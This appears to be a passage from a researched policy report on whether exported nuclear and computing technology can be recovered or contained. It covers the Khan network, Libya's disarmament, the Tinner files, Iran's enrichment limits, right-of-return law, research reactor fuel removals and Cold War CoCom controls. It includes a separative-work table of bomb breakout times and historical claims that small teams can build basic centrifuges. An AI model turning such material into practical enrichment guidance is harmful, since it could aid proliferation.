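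American officials had worried about this work for a decade, because the Dutch and West German research was unclassified. In 1960, Atomic Energy Commission staff recommended secrecy for the technology and safeguards on centrifuge exports. They expected secrecy to protect only the latest advances.

Khan was working for Urenco in the Netherlands when India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. He copied blueprints, returned to Pakistan and used his contacts in Europe to equip an enrichment plant at Kahuta, which produced the fuel for Pakistan's first bomb. Pakistan's first two centrifuge models followed early Urenco designs. The United States and its allies tried to stop or slow the programme, but the National Security Archive calls this effort half-hearted, because Cold War priorities came first. Pakistan's success is therefore weak evidence about what a more determined effort to control the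 technology could have done.

### Khan's customers

Khan began selling old Pakistani parts and blueprints through middlemen. According to Treverton and Arms's *The father of Iran's nuclear programme*, Iran became his first customer in 1987. Iran received its first blueprints and components that year and kept its programme secret until 2002.

The fullest account of Khan's dealings with Libya is *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Khan offered centrifuge technology to a senior Libyan official in January 1984, but the official thought it too demanding for Libya's industry and scientists. Under a later deal, Libya received some drawings and components of a basic model, the L-1, in January 1991. The Libyans felt they had overpaid. In 1992 the UN Security Council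 imposed an embargo on Libya, and much of the equipment Libya had ordered stayed in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists saw it and received some of it.

Libya returned to Khan in 1995. Two years later it received 20 assembled L-1 machines and components for another 200. In 2000 it received two L-2s, a later model, and ordered 5,000 more, then raised the order to 10,000. Khan's network arranged for firms and individuals in 13 countries to make and ship the parts and equipment. Libya paid at least $100 million for a package that included on-site training, according to Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004).

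### What Libya managed to run

Libya started its centrifuge work in the early 1980s with the help of a foreign expert. When he left in 1992, it still had no working machine. It completed its first successful test of a single L-1 centrifuge by October 2000 and then began installing cascades of 9, 19 and 64 machines. None of the cascades was complete when Libya moved the equipment for security reasons in April 2002. Libya said it had never put uranium into any of them.

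L-2 components began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002, but none were rotating parts, so Libya could not build a working centrifuge from the thousands of pieces it had. It had also bought a precision workshop to support the programme and received a set of weapon documents from the network. The IAEA concluded that Libya could not design or manufacture nuclear weapon components, and found no sign that it had tried.

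Some of this history relies on Libya's own account. The inspectors described many Libyan statements as "not inconsistent" with their findings, meaning that they lacked the information to confirm them but knew of nothing that contradicted them. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kadafi Fulfills Vow to Cede Nuclear Materials*, the American officials who first saw the equipment said they were startled by how advanced the programme was for a technologically underdeveloped country. The inspectors' caution and the officials' surprise can both be justified, because Libya had bought far more than it could operate.

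### What left Libya

In October 2003 Western intelligence agencies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge components from a Malaysian factory to Libya. On 19 December Libya announced that it would give up its weapons programmes. Commentators disagreed about why (Senate hearing, US Congress 2004), and some credited the American show of force in Iraq.

On 27 January 2004 an American and British team flew about 25 tonnes (55,000 pounds) of uranium hexafluoride, centrifuge equipment and other material out of Libya, along with the country's nuclear weapon designs. The aircraft landed in Tennessee, where scientists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were waiting for the cargo. The US Department of Energy (2004) planned to evaluate, test and destroy the material in the United States.

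A much larger shipment followed in March. The team prepared another 1,000 tons of material, enough to fill 55 truck trailers (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2014). It included more centrifuge parts, over 38 tons of a special high-strength steel, missiles, and a prefabricated uranium conversion plant that Libya had partly assembled but never used.

Libya kept its Soviet-built research reactor and 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger, both subject to inspection. It also still had two boxes of microfiches with designs for other nuclear plants, including a pilot plant for separating plutonium. Libya had left these out of the history it supplied in 2003, and gave inspectors access to them in December 2006, three years after the renunciation. The boxes were not numbered in sequence, so others may have been missing, although Libya said it had received only two.

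The removal recovered nearly all of the goods, and its success depended on the Libyan government's decision to cooperate. Inspectors got more access than Libya's agreements required and could check deliveries against the accounts of Khan's suppliers. The removal also came before Libya had trained a workforce that could rebuild the machines. Nobody could take back what Libyan technicians had learned, but after two decades they had not completed a cascade.

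### The files that remained

Much of the network's sensitive information, including centrifuge and weapon designs, was in electronic form, which the IAEA called a matter of serious concern. The removal from Libya did not affect copies elsewhere.

Swiss investigators found one large collection in 2004, when they seized computers from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, who had made centrifuge parts for Libya. Albright (2008) reports in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* that the files included designs for smaller and more sophisticated nuclear weapons than the one whose design was found in Libya. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others were bound to have received the designs, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them.

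In November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered the destruction of the material. Albright and Rietz's *Closing the Tinners' Swiss Criminal Case* puts it at about 900,000 files on more than 80 computer drives. IAEA staff oversaw the work. A year later federal prosecutors found copies in their own archives, including 58 pages on making nuclear weapons. Officials let the prosecutors use versions with filler text in place of the sensitive passages and later destroyed the copies too, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*. Foreign governments and the IAEA also held some of the evidence, and the Swiss order did not apply to them.

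Containing the designs was only part of the reason for destroying them. The Swiss president said the government wanted to keep them from terrorists. A diplomat quoted by Crail, in *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*, suspected that it wanted to erase evidence of the Tinners' work with Western intelligence agencies, and Albright and Rietz also thought so. The cabinet's secrecy about its order made a thorough search difficult. A more open effort might have found every copy in Switzerland, but not those abroad. One weapon design reportedly turned up on computers in Bangkok and several other cities, and in 2012 Albright and Rietz wrote that the Tinners were suspected of still having secret designs. None of this establishes that another state has built anything from a surviving copy.

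### Can a small team build centrifuges alone?

For some states, the missing files may not matter much. Kemp (2014) argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly all states can now make the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Peter Jenkins, who was British ambassador to the IAEA when Libya disarmed, wrote in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that 13 of the 20 had built enrichment facilities without outside help.

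In the early 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission paid the Union Carbide Nuclear Company to build centrifuges, partly to learn how easily other countries might do so. Within 15 months a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component and was running a cascade at 80 percent efficiency. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp's description of a plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, would fit in a high-school cafeteria, and could be built by a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians.

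The Union Carbide team had advantages that a poor country would lack. It worked for a large industrial contractor and drew on a Soviet design that Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer and former prisoner of war, had already reproduced in Virginia. In 1960 the company's own analysts estimated that an advanced industrial state would need about five years to produce highly enriched uranium, and that a non-industrial one would need about eight years and foreign assistance. In 1964 they raised the estimate for an advanced industrial state to eight years, or five with some knowledge of American work, and concluded that non-industrial states could not develop centrifuges on their own.

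Kemp's answer is that weapons technology has remained static while states' own capabilities "have steadily grown over the last half-century" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014). This is plausible, but the countries that succeeded alone include Italy and Sweden, whose success is little evidence that states with weak industries could do the same.

Libya seems to be the obvious counterexample, since it failed even with drawings, parts and trainers. Kemp accepts it as an exception. In MIT News' *3 Questions* he said that the remaining difficulty is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and that Libya's political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions seem to have held it back. He added that barriers to technology can make such weaknesses worse. The disagreement is therefore partly about what puts a machine within a state's reach. Libya probably qualified if this requires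 only tools and published information, but not if it also requires an organisation that can find out why a rotor crashes and correct it.

Libya's record may also look worse than it was because the programme ended early. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987. It made small tests with uranium gas 12 years later, in 1999, and again in 2002, but did not begin testing its first complete cascade of 164 machines until April 2006. That was 19 years after the first delivery, although Iran had suspended enrichment for about two of those years. Libya gave up 12 years after its first delivery from Khan, when it had run single machines and was assembling cascades. Although Libya had already spent most of the 1980s working on centrifuges with a foreign expert's help, its failure by 2003 does not show that it would never have succeeded.

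Supply controls are probably most effective against a state that buys the parts for its programme from others. Libya depended on foreign suppliers for its rotors, and by 2004 the network that might have delivered them was collapsing. A state that makes its own parts is much less vulnerable, though Jenkins reports that Kemp acknowledges controls still cause delays and make high-performance machines harder to build. Removing hardware is also less effective against such a state, because experienced centrifuge engineers can build more machines.

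### Iran's limits of 2015

Iran had such engineers by the time other governments seriously tried to restrain it. After its plants were exposed, it suspended enrichment in November 2003, while diplomats offered reactor technology and guaranteed fuel if it would give up the programme. The talks failed. Iran resumed making centrifuges in June 2004 and enriching uranium in January 2006, and three months later it was testing the complete cascade. Iran had stopped using the machines during the suspension but had kept the ability to build them.

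By 2014 Iran had 19,000 centrifuges. Its 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers limited the centrifuges it could operate and the enriched uranium it could keep. The agreement also capped enrichment at 3.67 percent uranium-235, compared with the about 90 percent needed for a bomb.

Such limits are meant to lengthen the time Iran would need to make material for one bomb. A standard calculation shows how they do this. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units, and the early centrifuges that Urenco's partners developed did one unit a year or less. The example here is a hypothetical plant with 5,000 machines that each do one unit a year. It assumes that a bomb takes 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent and that the waste contains 0.3 percent uranium-235.

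| Starting material | Work needed per kilogram of 90 percent uranium | Time for 25 kilograms |
|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 193 units | 11.6 months |
| Uranium at 3.67 percent | 69 units | 4 months |
| Uranium at 60 percent | 4.5 units | 8 days |

Almost two thirds of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 3.67 percent, because most of the effort goes into removing the bulk of the uranium-238. A cap on enrichment therefore needs a limit on the stockpile as well. The plant would need about 665 kilograms of 3.67 percent uranium to finish in four months, and with less it would have to start partly from natural uranium. Limiting the number of centrifuges lengthens every time in the table, and half as many centrifuges would take twice as long. The times exclude any delay in rearranging the cascades and the time needed to turn the uranium into a weapon.

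Jenkins asked in 2014 whether a large cut in centrifuges was worth insisting on if Kemp was right, since a state determined to have a bomb could build a small secret plant instead of using the one inspectors visited. He suggested that convincing evidence of Iran's intentions, with inspection continuing at its existing level, might be enough. But cutting the number of centrifuges at declared plants still lengthens the warning inspectors can give if a government changes its mind and uses the machines it already has.

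President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement during his first term, and Iran later far exceeded the cap. By June 2025, less than ten years after the agreement, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. On the assumptions used for the table, one bomb would require about 38 kilograms of this uranium, so Iran had enough for eleven. A real plant would waste more of the uranium, leaving enough for fewer bombs. Iran has long denied that it wants a bomb.

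The agreement delayed Iran's progress for as long as Iran observed it. Iranian engineers kept their knowledge, so they could return to higher enrichment without needing someone like Khan to teach them again.

### What inspectors cannot account for

Israel and the United States tried to destroy the plants instead. Their 12-day bombing campaign in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants but one, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The exception was a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared on 12 June. Inspectors had planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began.

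Inspectors visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost every day before the strikes, but Iran has not let them return to any of the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, with further strikes on nuclear facilities, and the heavy fighting died down in April. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power station in September. That month, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

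The IAEA said in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that its inspectors cannot verify the location or condition of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or the whereabouts of another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels (The Business Times, *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). They also do not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is, whether it works or whether it contains nuclear material. The agency can therefore no longer conclude that Iran has not diverted material from peaceful use. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said in June that there was a widespread impression that the highly enriched stock was still near the Isfahan plant, but his inspectors have not been able to check.

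The strikes clearly reduced the number of plants Iran can use. They did not recover the uranium, and they ended the inspections that had measured it. The time they gained depends on whether Iran can still reach the uranium and whether it has working centrifuges elsewhere. Uranium enriched to 60 percent needs so little further enrichment that a small plant would be enough, and small plants are the hardest to find. The US State Department is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. In early November, Iran argued that it need not accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it again.

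## Nuclear fuel sent back, and the legal right to demand it

Iran enriched its uranium in its own plants, but many other states imported highly enriched uranium, which contains at least 20 percent uranium-235. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers share the civilian uses of nuclear energy, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. Congress rewrote the McMahon Act the following August to permit such cooperation. Both superpowers, along with a few smaller suppliers, exported research reactors to many countries during the 1950s and 1960s, and many of these reactors used highly enriched uranium as fuel (Bleek, *Project Vinca*, 2003).

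A research reactor supplies neutrons for experiments, and highly enriched fuel lets a small core produce many of them. The same fuel is also useful for making a bomb. Before it goes into a reactor, it is barely radioactive, so a thief can carry it safely, and extracting the uranium takes fairly simple chemistry.

Since 1978 American law has required most nuclear cooperation agreements to include a right of return, which lets the United States demand its exports back if the recipient breaks certain conditions. The United States appears never to have invoked this right, but separate American and Russian programmes that negotiate and pay for the return of fuel have removed tonnes of material.

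### CIRUS and the Indian test of 1974

The right of return followed an export that went wrong. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, CIRUS, near Bombay. It cost about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million as foreign aid, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996), a campaign group. The United States supplied the heavy water, which is made with a heavier form of hydrogen and slows neutrons while absorbing very few of them. Reactors of this type produce plutonium very efficiently. CIRUS started up in July 1960.

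Both suppliers stipulated that India use their exports only for peaceful purposes, Dawn reported, but the reactor was not subject to IAEA inspections, which did not yet exist when Canada sold it. The National Security Archive describes the Canadian agreement's safeguards as minimal and says they left India wide scope to make plutonium from the spent fuel. India insisted that "peaceful purposes" included explosions. In 1968, Canadian officials were unsettled to learn that India might be working on a nuclear device. In May 1974, India exploded one made with plutonium from CIRUS and called the test peaceful.

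Canada promptly cut off nuclear exports to India, but the United States, which had also supplied a power station at Tarapur, did not. American officials treated the test as Canada's problem until a Senate committee learned in 1976 that the heavy water in CIRUS was American.

Neither supplier recovered anything. India kept the reactor, the heavy water and the plutonium, and it ran CIRUS until 2010. The reactor kept running after the Canadian cut-off because a heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, so India did not need enriched fuel from abroad. Heavy water also lasts for years because a reactor does not use it up as it does fuel. Dawn reported that CIRUS went on to produce much of the plutonium for India's weapons. India denied breaking its promise to the suppliers, who had no inspectors at the reactor and no practical way to enforce their own reading of that promise.

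### What the law of 1978 allows

Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which amended section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Before a country can receive American reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel, it must have a "123 agreement" with the United States. The section sets nine conditions for these agreements. Under the fourth, the right of return, set out in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the United States may require the return of its exports if the other country explodes a nuclear device, or terminates or abrogates an agreement for IAEA safeguards. Agreements with the other four recognised nuclear powers (Britain, China, France and Russia) need not include this condition.

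The right covers nuclear material and equipment transferred under the agreement, and any "special nuclear material", such as plutonium or enriched uranium, that the recipient produces with them. If the United States had supplied CIRUS to India under such an agreement, it could have claimed the plutonium as well as the reactor. But the right depends on a clause in the agreement, so the 1978 Act created no such claim to things exported earlier without one.

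The clause doesn't cover what people have learned, but the ninth condition partly addresses know-how. If the recipient uses "sensitive nuclear technology" from the United States to build a plant, the plant and its products fall under the same conditions as the original export. This technology includes unpublished information on how to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel. The United States could therefore claim a plant built with American know-how, although the engineers could still build another.

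The President can exempt an agreement from any of the nine conditions, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) notes that the 1978 Act also provided for halting exports to a country that tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement. A halt is much easier to enforce than a demand for return, because the United States can stop its own shipments without anyone's help.

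### How the agreement with India words it

India was the hardest case for the new law. It had nuclear weapons but was not a recognised nuclear power, so American law and the guidelines of the main supplier countries restricted nuclear trade with it, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* explains. In 2006 Congress let the President waive some of the usual requirements. According to *India and the US-India Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, an essay from the Indian defence institute IDSA, the right of return still applied because India had obtained an exemption only from the condition that inspectors cover all its nuclear activities.

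The two governments published their agreement in August 2007, and it entered into force in December 2008. The State Department's *U.S and India Release Text of 123 Agreement* (2007) gives both countries the right of return but makes it slow and expensive to use. A government that wants its exports back must first give a year's notice that it is ending the agreement, and state its reasons. The two sides then consult. If they fail to resolve the matter, the government that gave notice may stop cooperating and demand the return of listed items. Before anything leaves, it must consult again, giving special weight to keeping the other side's reactors running without interruption, and pay the items' fair market value and the costs of removing them. Both governments must also be satisfied that the transfer is safe.

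Under the article on termination, which does not mention nuclear tests, the two governments are to consider whether the trouble arose from a changed security environment or from similar actions by other states. The Indian journalist Varadarajan (2007) read this as an attempt to distinguish an unprovoked Indian test from one that followed a test by, presumably, China or Pakistan. He added that the United States is not obliged to accept the excuse, and that the text unambiguously grants the right of return.

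In 2008 Under Secretary of State William Burns and his colleague John Rood told senators that if India tested a nuclear device, the United States would end the agreement and ask for all its equipment, material and fuel back, Rediff reported. But the agreement also commits the United States to supporting an Indian fuel reserve to cover any interruption in supply over the reactors' lifetime, and the right of return is not meant to weaken this commitment. The agreement does not specify how the United States could both demand its fuel back and respect India's right to a reserve.

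### Why nobody has used it

The United States has had little occasion to use its right of return. Apart from the recognised nuclear powers, only India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since 1978, and none of them had a 123 agreement that included this right at the time.

Even with such an agreement, a supplier might not want everything back. The IDSA essay pointed out in 2007 that nobody had ever moved a used reactor, and doubted that any American state would accept a foreign one. It jokingly suggested that India should insist on the United States taking its reactors away after a test and paying for the removal. A power reactor that has run for years is a large radioactive structure, and its original supplier has no use for it. Unused fuel would be far easier to ship.

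The timing is a more serious weakness, because if the trigger is a nuclear explosion, the recipient already has a working device when the supplier demands the fuel back. Returning the fuel might limit how many more bombs the recipient can build, but even this is uncertain for India. The agreement allows the United States to send only low-enriched uranium, apart from small samples, and keeps American exports under inspection. It does not cover India's weapons plants. A recall would therefore take fuel from civilian power stations without affecting the weapons programme. The threat of a recall may still deter a test, since India would lose electricity and a large investment, but the promise of compensation weakens that threat.

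The agreement does more to stop misuse of exports that stay in India. The obligations to use them peacefully and keep them under safeguards continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the items remain usable and under Indian control. Inspectors can check compliance without moving a reactor.

### Bringing research reactor fuel home

The programmes that have recovered nuclear material rely on persuasion. They work partly by converting research reactors to low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20 percent uranium-235. Engineers can often make up for the lower enrichment by packing more uranium into each piece of fuel, so the reactor still produces enough neutrons. The host then no longer needs the old fuel and can send it back. The US Department of Energy (2025) was still requesting money to convert or shut down reactors that use highly enriched uranium.

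The United States first took back fuel it had supplied itself, and made substantial progress. Returning Soviet-supplied fuel to Russia took longer. In 1999 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began talks on a general agreement, but they disagreed over cost and other matters. An IAEA official told Bleek that the Americans were there mainly for nonproliferation, the IAEA for safety, and the Russians to make money. The United States also arranged removals one at a time, and some of the material did not go back to its supplier. In 1994 it removed almost 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from Kazakhstan, and in 1998 Britain accepted material from another removal.

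*NNSA Removes Highly Enriched Uranium from Venezuela* (2026) gives the latest official total. Since 1996, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, and its predecessors have removed more than 7,350 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from "dozens of countries" or confirmed its disposal. This total is larger than the amount sent home because it includes material disposed of in other ways. An older count, in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Partnership Successfully Removes All Remaining HEU From Uzbekistan*, was 28 countries plus Taiwan that had given up all their highly enriched uranium. Russian-supplied material had left 11 countries completely.

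Venezuela gave up its reactor's last 13.5 kilograms of uranium in 2026. Research at the reactor ended in 1991, so the uranium had been surplus for 35 years. Once the governments had agreed, a team removed it less than six weeks after first visiting the site. They drove it 100 miles to a port, and a British ship carried it to the United States, which planned to turn it into lower-enriched reactor fuel.

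### The removal from Vinča

The removal of fuel from the Vinča Institute near Belgrade in August 2002 is unusually well documented, because Bleek interviewed many of those involved. Yugoslavia built the institute's main reactor with Soviet help in 1959. The reactor first ran on uranium enriched to 2 percent, but in 1976 it switched to Soviet fuel enriched to 80 percent. The institute closed the reactor in 1984 over safety concerns and kept the unused fuel.

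This fuel contained 48.4 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 5,046 small aluminium-clad pieces, or slugs. The American government's estimate that this was enough for two and a half bombs assumed a fairly sophisticated design. It was barely enough for one of the simplest type. Officials feared that terrorists would steal the fuel or that it would be sold to a state such as Iraq, though one State Department official thought people had exaggerated the danger to gain support for removing the fuel.

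American officials had known about the uranium since the mid-1990s. They did not want to give the Yugoslav leader Slobodan Milošević a bargaining chip, and Russia said it lacked the laws to take the fuel back. After Milošević fell in October 2000, the Americans saw an opportunity. But the new government refused to give up the fresh fuel unless someone also dealt with the institute's spent fuel, about 2.4 tons of uranium in deteriorating storage. The State Department said it had no authority to pay for a clean-up.

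Private donors made the deal possible. The media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn had founded an organisation in 2001 to reduce nuclear and other threats. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Commits $5 Million To Help Secure Vulnerable Nuclear Weapons Material* (2002), it promised up to $5 million. Bleek lists these payments and commitments:

| Who paid | What for | Amount |
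|---|---|---|
| State Department | Payment to Yugoslavia for the fresh fuel, including $20,000 for transport | $720,000 |
| State Department | Russian casks and flight | $467,000 |
| State Department | Separating the uranium from the aluminium in Russia | $912,000 |
| Department of Energy | Diluting the uranium below 20 percent in Russia | about $400,000 |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative | Clean-up at Vinča | up to $5 million |
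| IAEA | Clean-up at Vinča | about $2 million |

The State Department based the payment to Yugoslavia on the market value of the uranium, although extracting and diluting it cost almost twice as much. The contract described the money as covering packing and removal, because officials did not want to suggest that such material had a price. The department also promised a donors' conference and visits to the United States for Vinča scientists. Yugoslavia did consent, but under pressure. In the last days of the talks, according to one participant, the Americans implied that other aid depended on shipping the uranium the following month.

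The operation took little more than a week. Shipping containers arrived on 14 August, and Yugoslav scientists packed the fuel in 20 hours over the next two days. IAEA inspectors checked the records, analysed the fuel and sealed the containers. Before dawn on 22 August, three convoys, two of them decoys, left by different routes, and 1,200 armed guards protected the hour-long drive to the airport. The aircraft took off shortly after eight and landed at Ulyanovsk in Russia. A truck then took the fuel to a nuclear institute about 60 miles away for dilution.

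The host country waited much longer for what it had been promised. A year later, the IAEA had spent only about $500,000 of the clean-up money, and the donors' conference had not taken place. The spent fuel finally left for Russia in 2010. NS Energy put the contract for that stage at $25 million, of which Serbia pledged $11 million, more than any other contributor.

### Why the fuel could go back, and what stayed

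Several things made it possible to recall Vinča's uranium. Inspectors knew how much there was and where it was, and could check that the quantity packed matched the records. Once it had gone, Yugoslavia could not replace it without buying more or mastering enrichment, which is difficult for most states. Iran's engineers, by contrast, could make more uranium if someone removed the existing stock. The institute also had no urgent use for the fuel and wanted help with its waste. At a working reactor, low-enriched fuel can serve as a substitute, so scientists can continue most of their research.

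These features also limit what can be concluded from the record. A government that gives up its highly enriched uranium has usually decided that it does not need a bomb, or at least that the offer is worth more than the option of building one. The thousands of kilograms recovered are therefore good evidence that suppliers can reduce the risk of theft or of a later change of mind, but much weaker evidence that they can recover material from a government that wants to keep it for weapons. Generous payments may also encourage other hosts to hold out for more, a risk that Bleek acknowledges but thinks worth taking.

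Two scientists at Vinča wrote to Belgrade newspapers that giving up the fuel would permanently rule out advanced nuclear technology. The shipment probably did make it harder for the institute to resume such work, but its staff kept their knowledge. Yugoslavia had run a nuclear weapons programme until the mid-1980s, and Bleek judged that it still had the technical base to support one. He suggested paying for civilian research at such institutes, partly so that their scientists would not sell their skills elsewhere.

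Plutonium can also stay behind if a state has separated it from the spent fuel, because the state can then store it far from the reactor or put it into weapons. Vinča's spent fuel contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, spread through tons of material, and the plutonium left with the fuel in 2010. The American total includes some plutonium that governments agreed to give up, but India has made no such agreement for the plutonium from CIRUS. Closing that reactor in 2010 stopped production there, but India kept the plutonium it had already separated.

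## Western computers and machine tools in the Soviet Union

During the Cold War, Western firms sold the Soviet Union computers, machine tools and whole factories. Inspectors can count reactor fuel and ship it home, but Western governments had no comparable way to retrieve these exports. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States reinstated controls it had relaxed during the previous decade. By then, Soviet engineers had spent years copying American computers without catching up. Precision machine tools were a more lasting worry, because a missile or submarine made with them stays useful after the tools are out of date.

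### How CoCom worked, and what détente changed

CoCom, the Western export control committee, was not based on a treaty. In 1983 its members were the United States and 14 allies. It kept separate lists for munitions, nuclear items and dual-use goods, and most of its business concerned the dual-use list, according to Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*. A firm that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country applied to its own government, which could ask the committee for an exception. All the other members had to agree. But CoCom could not enforce its decisions, and members' rules for carrying them out sometimes differed a good deal.

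The United States also controlled many items that CoCom did not. According to the National Academies, America's allies at first tolerated its re-export rules because they depended on American aid and protection and could get many advanced products nowhere else. American firms lost this near-monopoly as Western Europe and Japan rebuilt their industries.

In 1969 Congress replaced the Export Control Act with a law that encouraged trade with the Soviet bloc. The National Security Council wanted to shorten the American list of controlled exports to match CoCom's, except for goods that only the United States could supply. President Nixon wanted Soviet concessions in return for trade and blocked several attempts to cut the list. Even so, the United States and its allies approved the sale of automotive and semiconductor factories, and American companies sold the Soviet Union some highly advanced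 machine tools and computers.

Export controls were only one influence on what the Soviet Union bought. It was short of Western currency, so it often chose suppliers whose governments offered cheap credit. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that all Soviet orders for American turnkey plants came during the brief period when the Soviet Union could borrow from the US Export-Import Bank. In 1977 West Germany and France supplied about $7 billion in official export credits to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, compared with $945 million from the United States. The agency thought export controls significantly restricted trade in only a few fields, including computers.

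### Copying IBM

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its East European partners decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of large computers that could run the same software. They called their version Ryad ("series"). The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) describes this as a low-risk choice, because it spared them much of the research and most of the software development. A second Ryad family was modeled on IBM's next line, the System/370. Soviet factories also copied American minicomputers and microprocessors.

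Copying still required skill, because Soviet engineers had to adapt American chip designs to what their own factories could make. A processor on a single chip is cheaper and more reliable than one spread over several, but it is harder to manufacture, so they often used several chips. The CIA also expected them to copy a later model of the American VAX minicomputer instead of the original. The later model's central processor needed only four circuit boards, down from 23 in the original.

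Spies and smugglers obtained what firms could not legally sell. Intelligence findings reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (1982) describe how East European agents approached American microelectronics firms through the firms' West European affiliates, and recruited scientists and sales staff travelling in Western Europe. Most of the military information went to the Soviet Union, but the East Europeans also used much of it, and could not otherwise have developed their computer industries as far as they had. The Heritage Foundation's *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* (1985) describes a well-known case in which VAX computers destined on paper for South Africa reached the Soviet Union through West Germany and Sweden.

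The purpose of the acquisitions is harder to establish. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* warns that many items, especially in electronics and computing, could serve several weapons programmes, and that some of the likely uses are the agency's estimates.

The Soviet Union legally bought a computer memory plant from a Japanese firm, but the purchase turned out badly. The plant, in Yerevan in Soviet Armenia, was built to make plated-wire memory, which stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. The firm handed it over in December 1976 and stopped making such memory itself the same year. The contract included enough documentation for Soviet engineers to build duplicate plants. Yet in its first 18 months the plant made fewer than eight million bits of memory, less than 5 percent of its rated output. The CIA blamed poor Soviet metals,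 not the Japanese equipment. The purchase may still have been reasonable, because plated-wire memory keeps its data without power and withstands radiation, and the United States used it in missiles. But it cost around a dollar a bit, when most other kinds of memory cost pennies or less.

### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The CIA compared the dates on which customers in each country first received equivalent civilian products. Its estimates use information available in November 1984.

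| Technology | American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor working memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
| Supercomputers | at least 9 years |
| Magnetic disks | about 10 years |

These figures understate the Soviet lag because they are based on the first machine delivered, however few the Soviet Union could make. The CIA would have added about four years for mainframes to account for quantity, quality and cost.

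Other estimates of the period are similar. During détente, *Time* reported that Western experts put Soviet computers three to ten years behind and saw no sign of the gap closing. In November 1985, after nearly six years of tighter controls, the CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program* put Soviet hardware four to ten years behind. These ranges are too wide to reveal a modest change, but they suggest that the sales of the 1970s had not closed the gap and that the later controls had not widened it dramatically.

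The Soviet Union had, however, narrowed the American lead in nearly all key military technologies, according to a 1983 intelligence estimate in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*. The technology available for future Soviet weapons was about five years behind the West's, though the lag was as much as 15 years in some vital areas of computing.

### Why the copies stayed behind

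A copied machine always arrives later than the original, because engineers have to wait for its release, obtain one, work out how it functions, redesign it for their own factories and start production. The first Ryad computers reached customers about seven years after the IBM machines they were modelled on. By then IBM was already delivering the System/370, and the Ryad version of that took another seven or eight years.

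As an illustration, if the speed of a computer at a given price doubled every two years, a machine seven years behind would have 1 ÷ 2^3.5, or about one eleventh, of the speed of the newest one. A copier that improved as fast as the leader would remain at one eleventh indefinitely, as in the earlier example of equal speeds. To close the gap, the Soviet Union had to copy faster or design something better itself.

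The CIA instead expected the gap to widen slightly, partly because of manufacturing. A factory that makes very large numbers of chips soon learns which steps spoil them, so a larger share of its chips work. Firms outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which would have given Soviet factories much less to learn from.

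Most of the reasons the CIA listed for the lag were domestic. Central planners could not respond quickly when a design changed. Secrecy kept institutes from learning about each other's work, and managers who had to meet quotas gained little by taking risks on new products. Officials also feared that people might use computers against the regime. Export controls were not on the list, but the CIA thought that a complete factory or detailed production know-how from the West or Japan could narrow a particular gap, at least for a time. Even if controls had not caused the lag, they could therefore help to prolong it by preventing such sales.

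The Soviet armed forces had computers despite the long average lag. The CIA believed there were enough for high-priority projects that needed only a few machines. The shortages affected ordinary factories and offices.

### The suspension of January 1980

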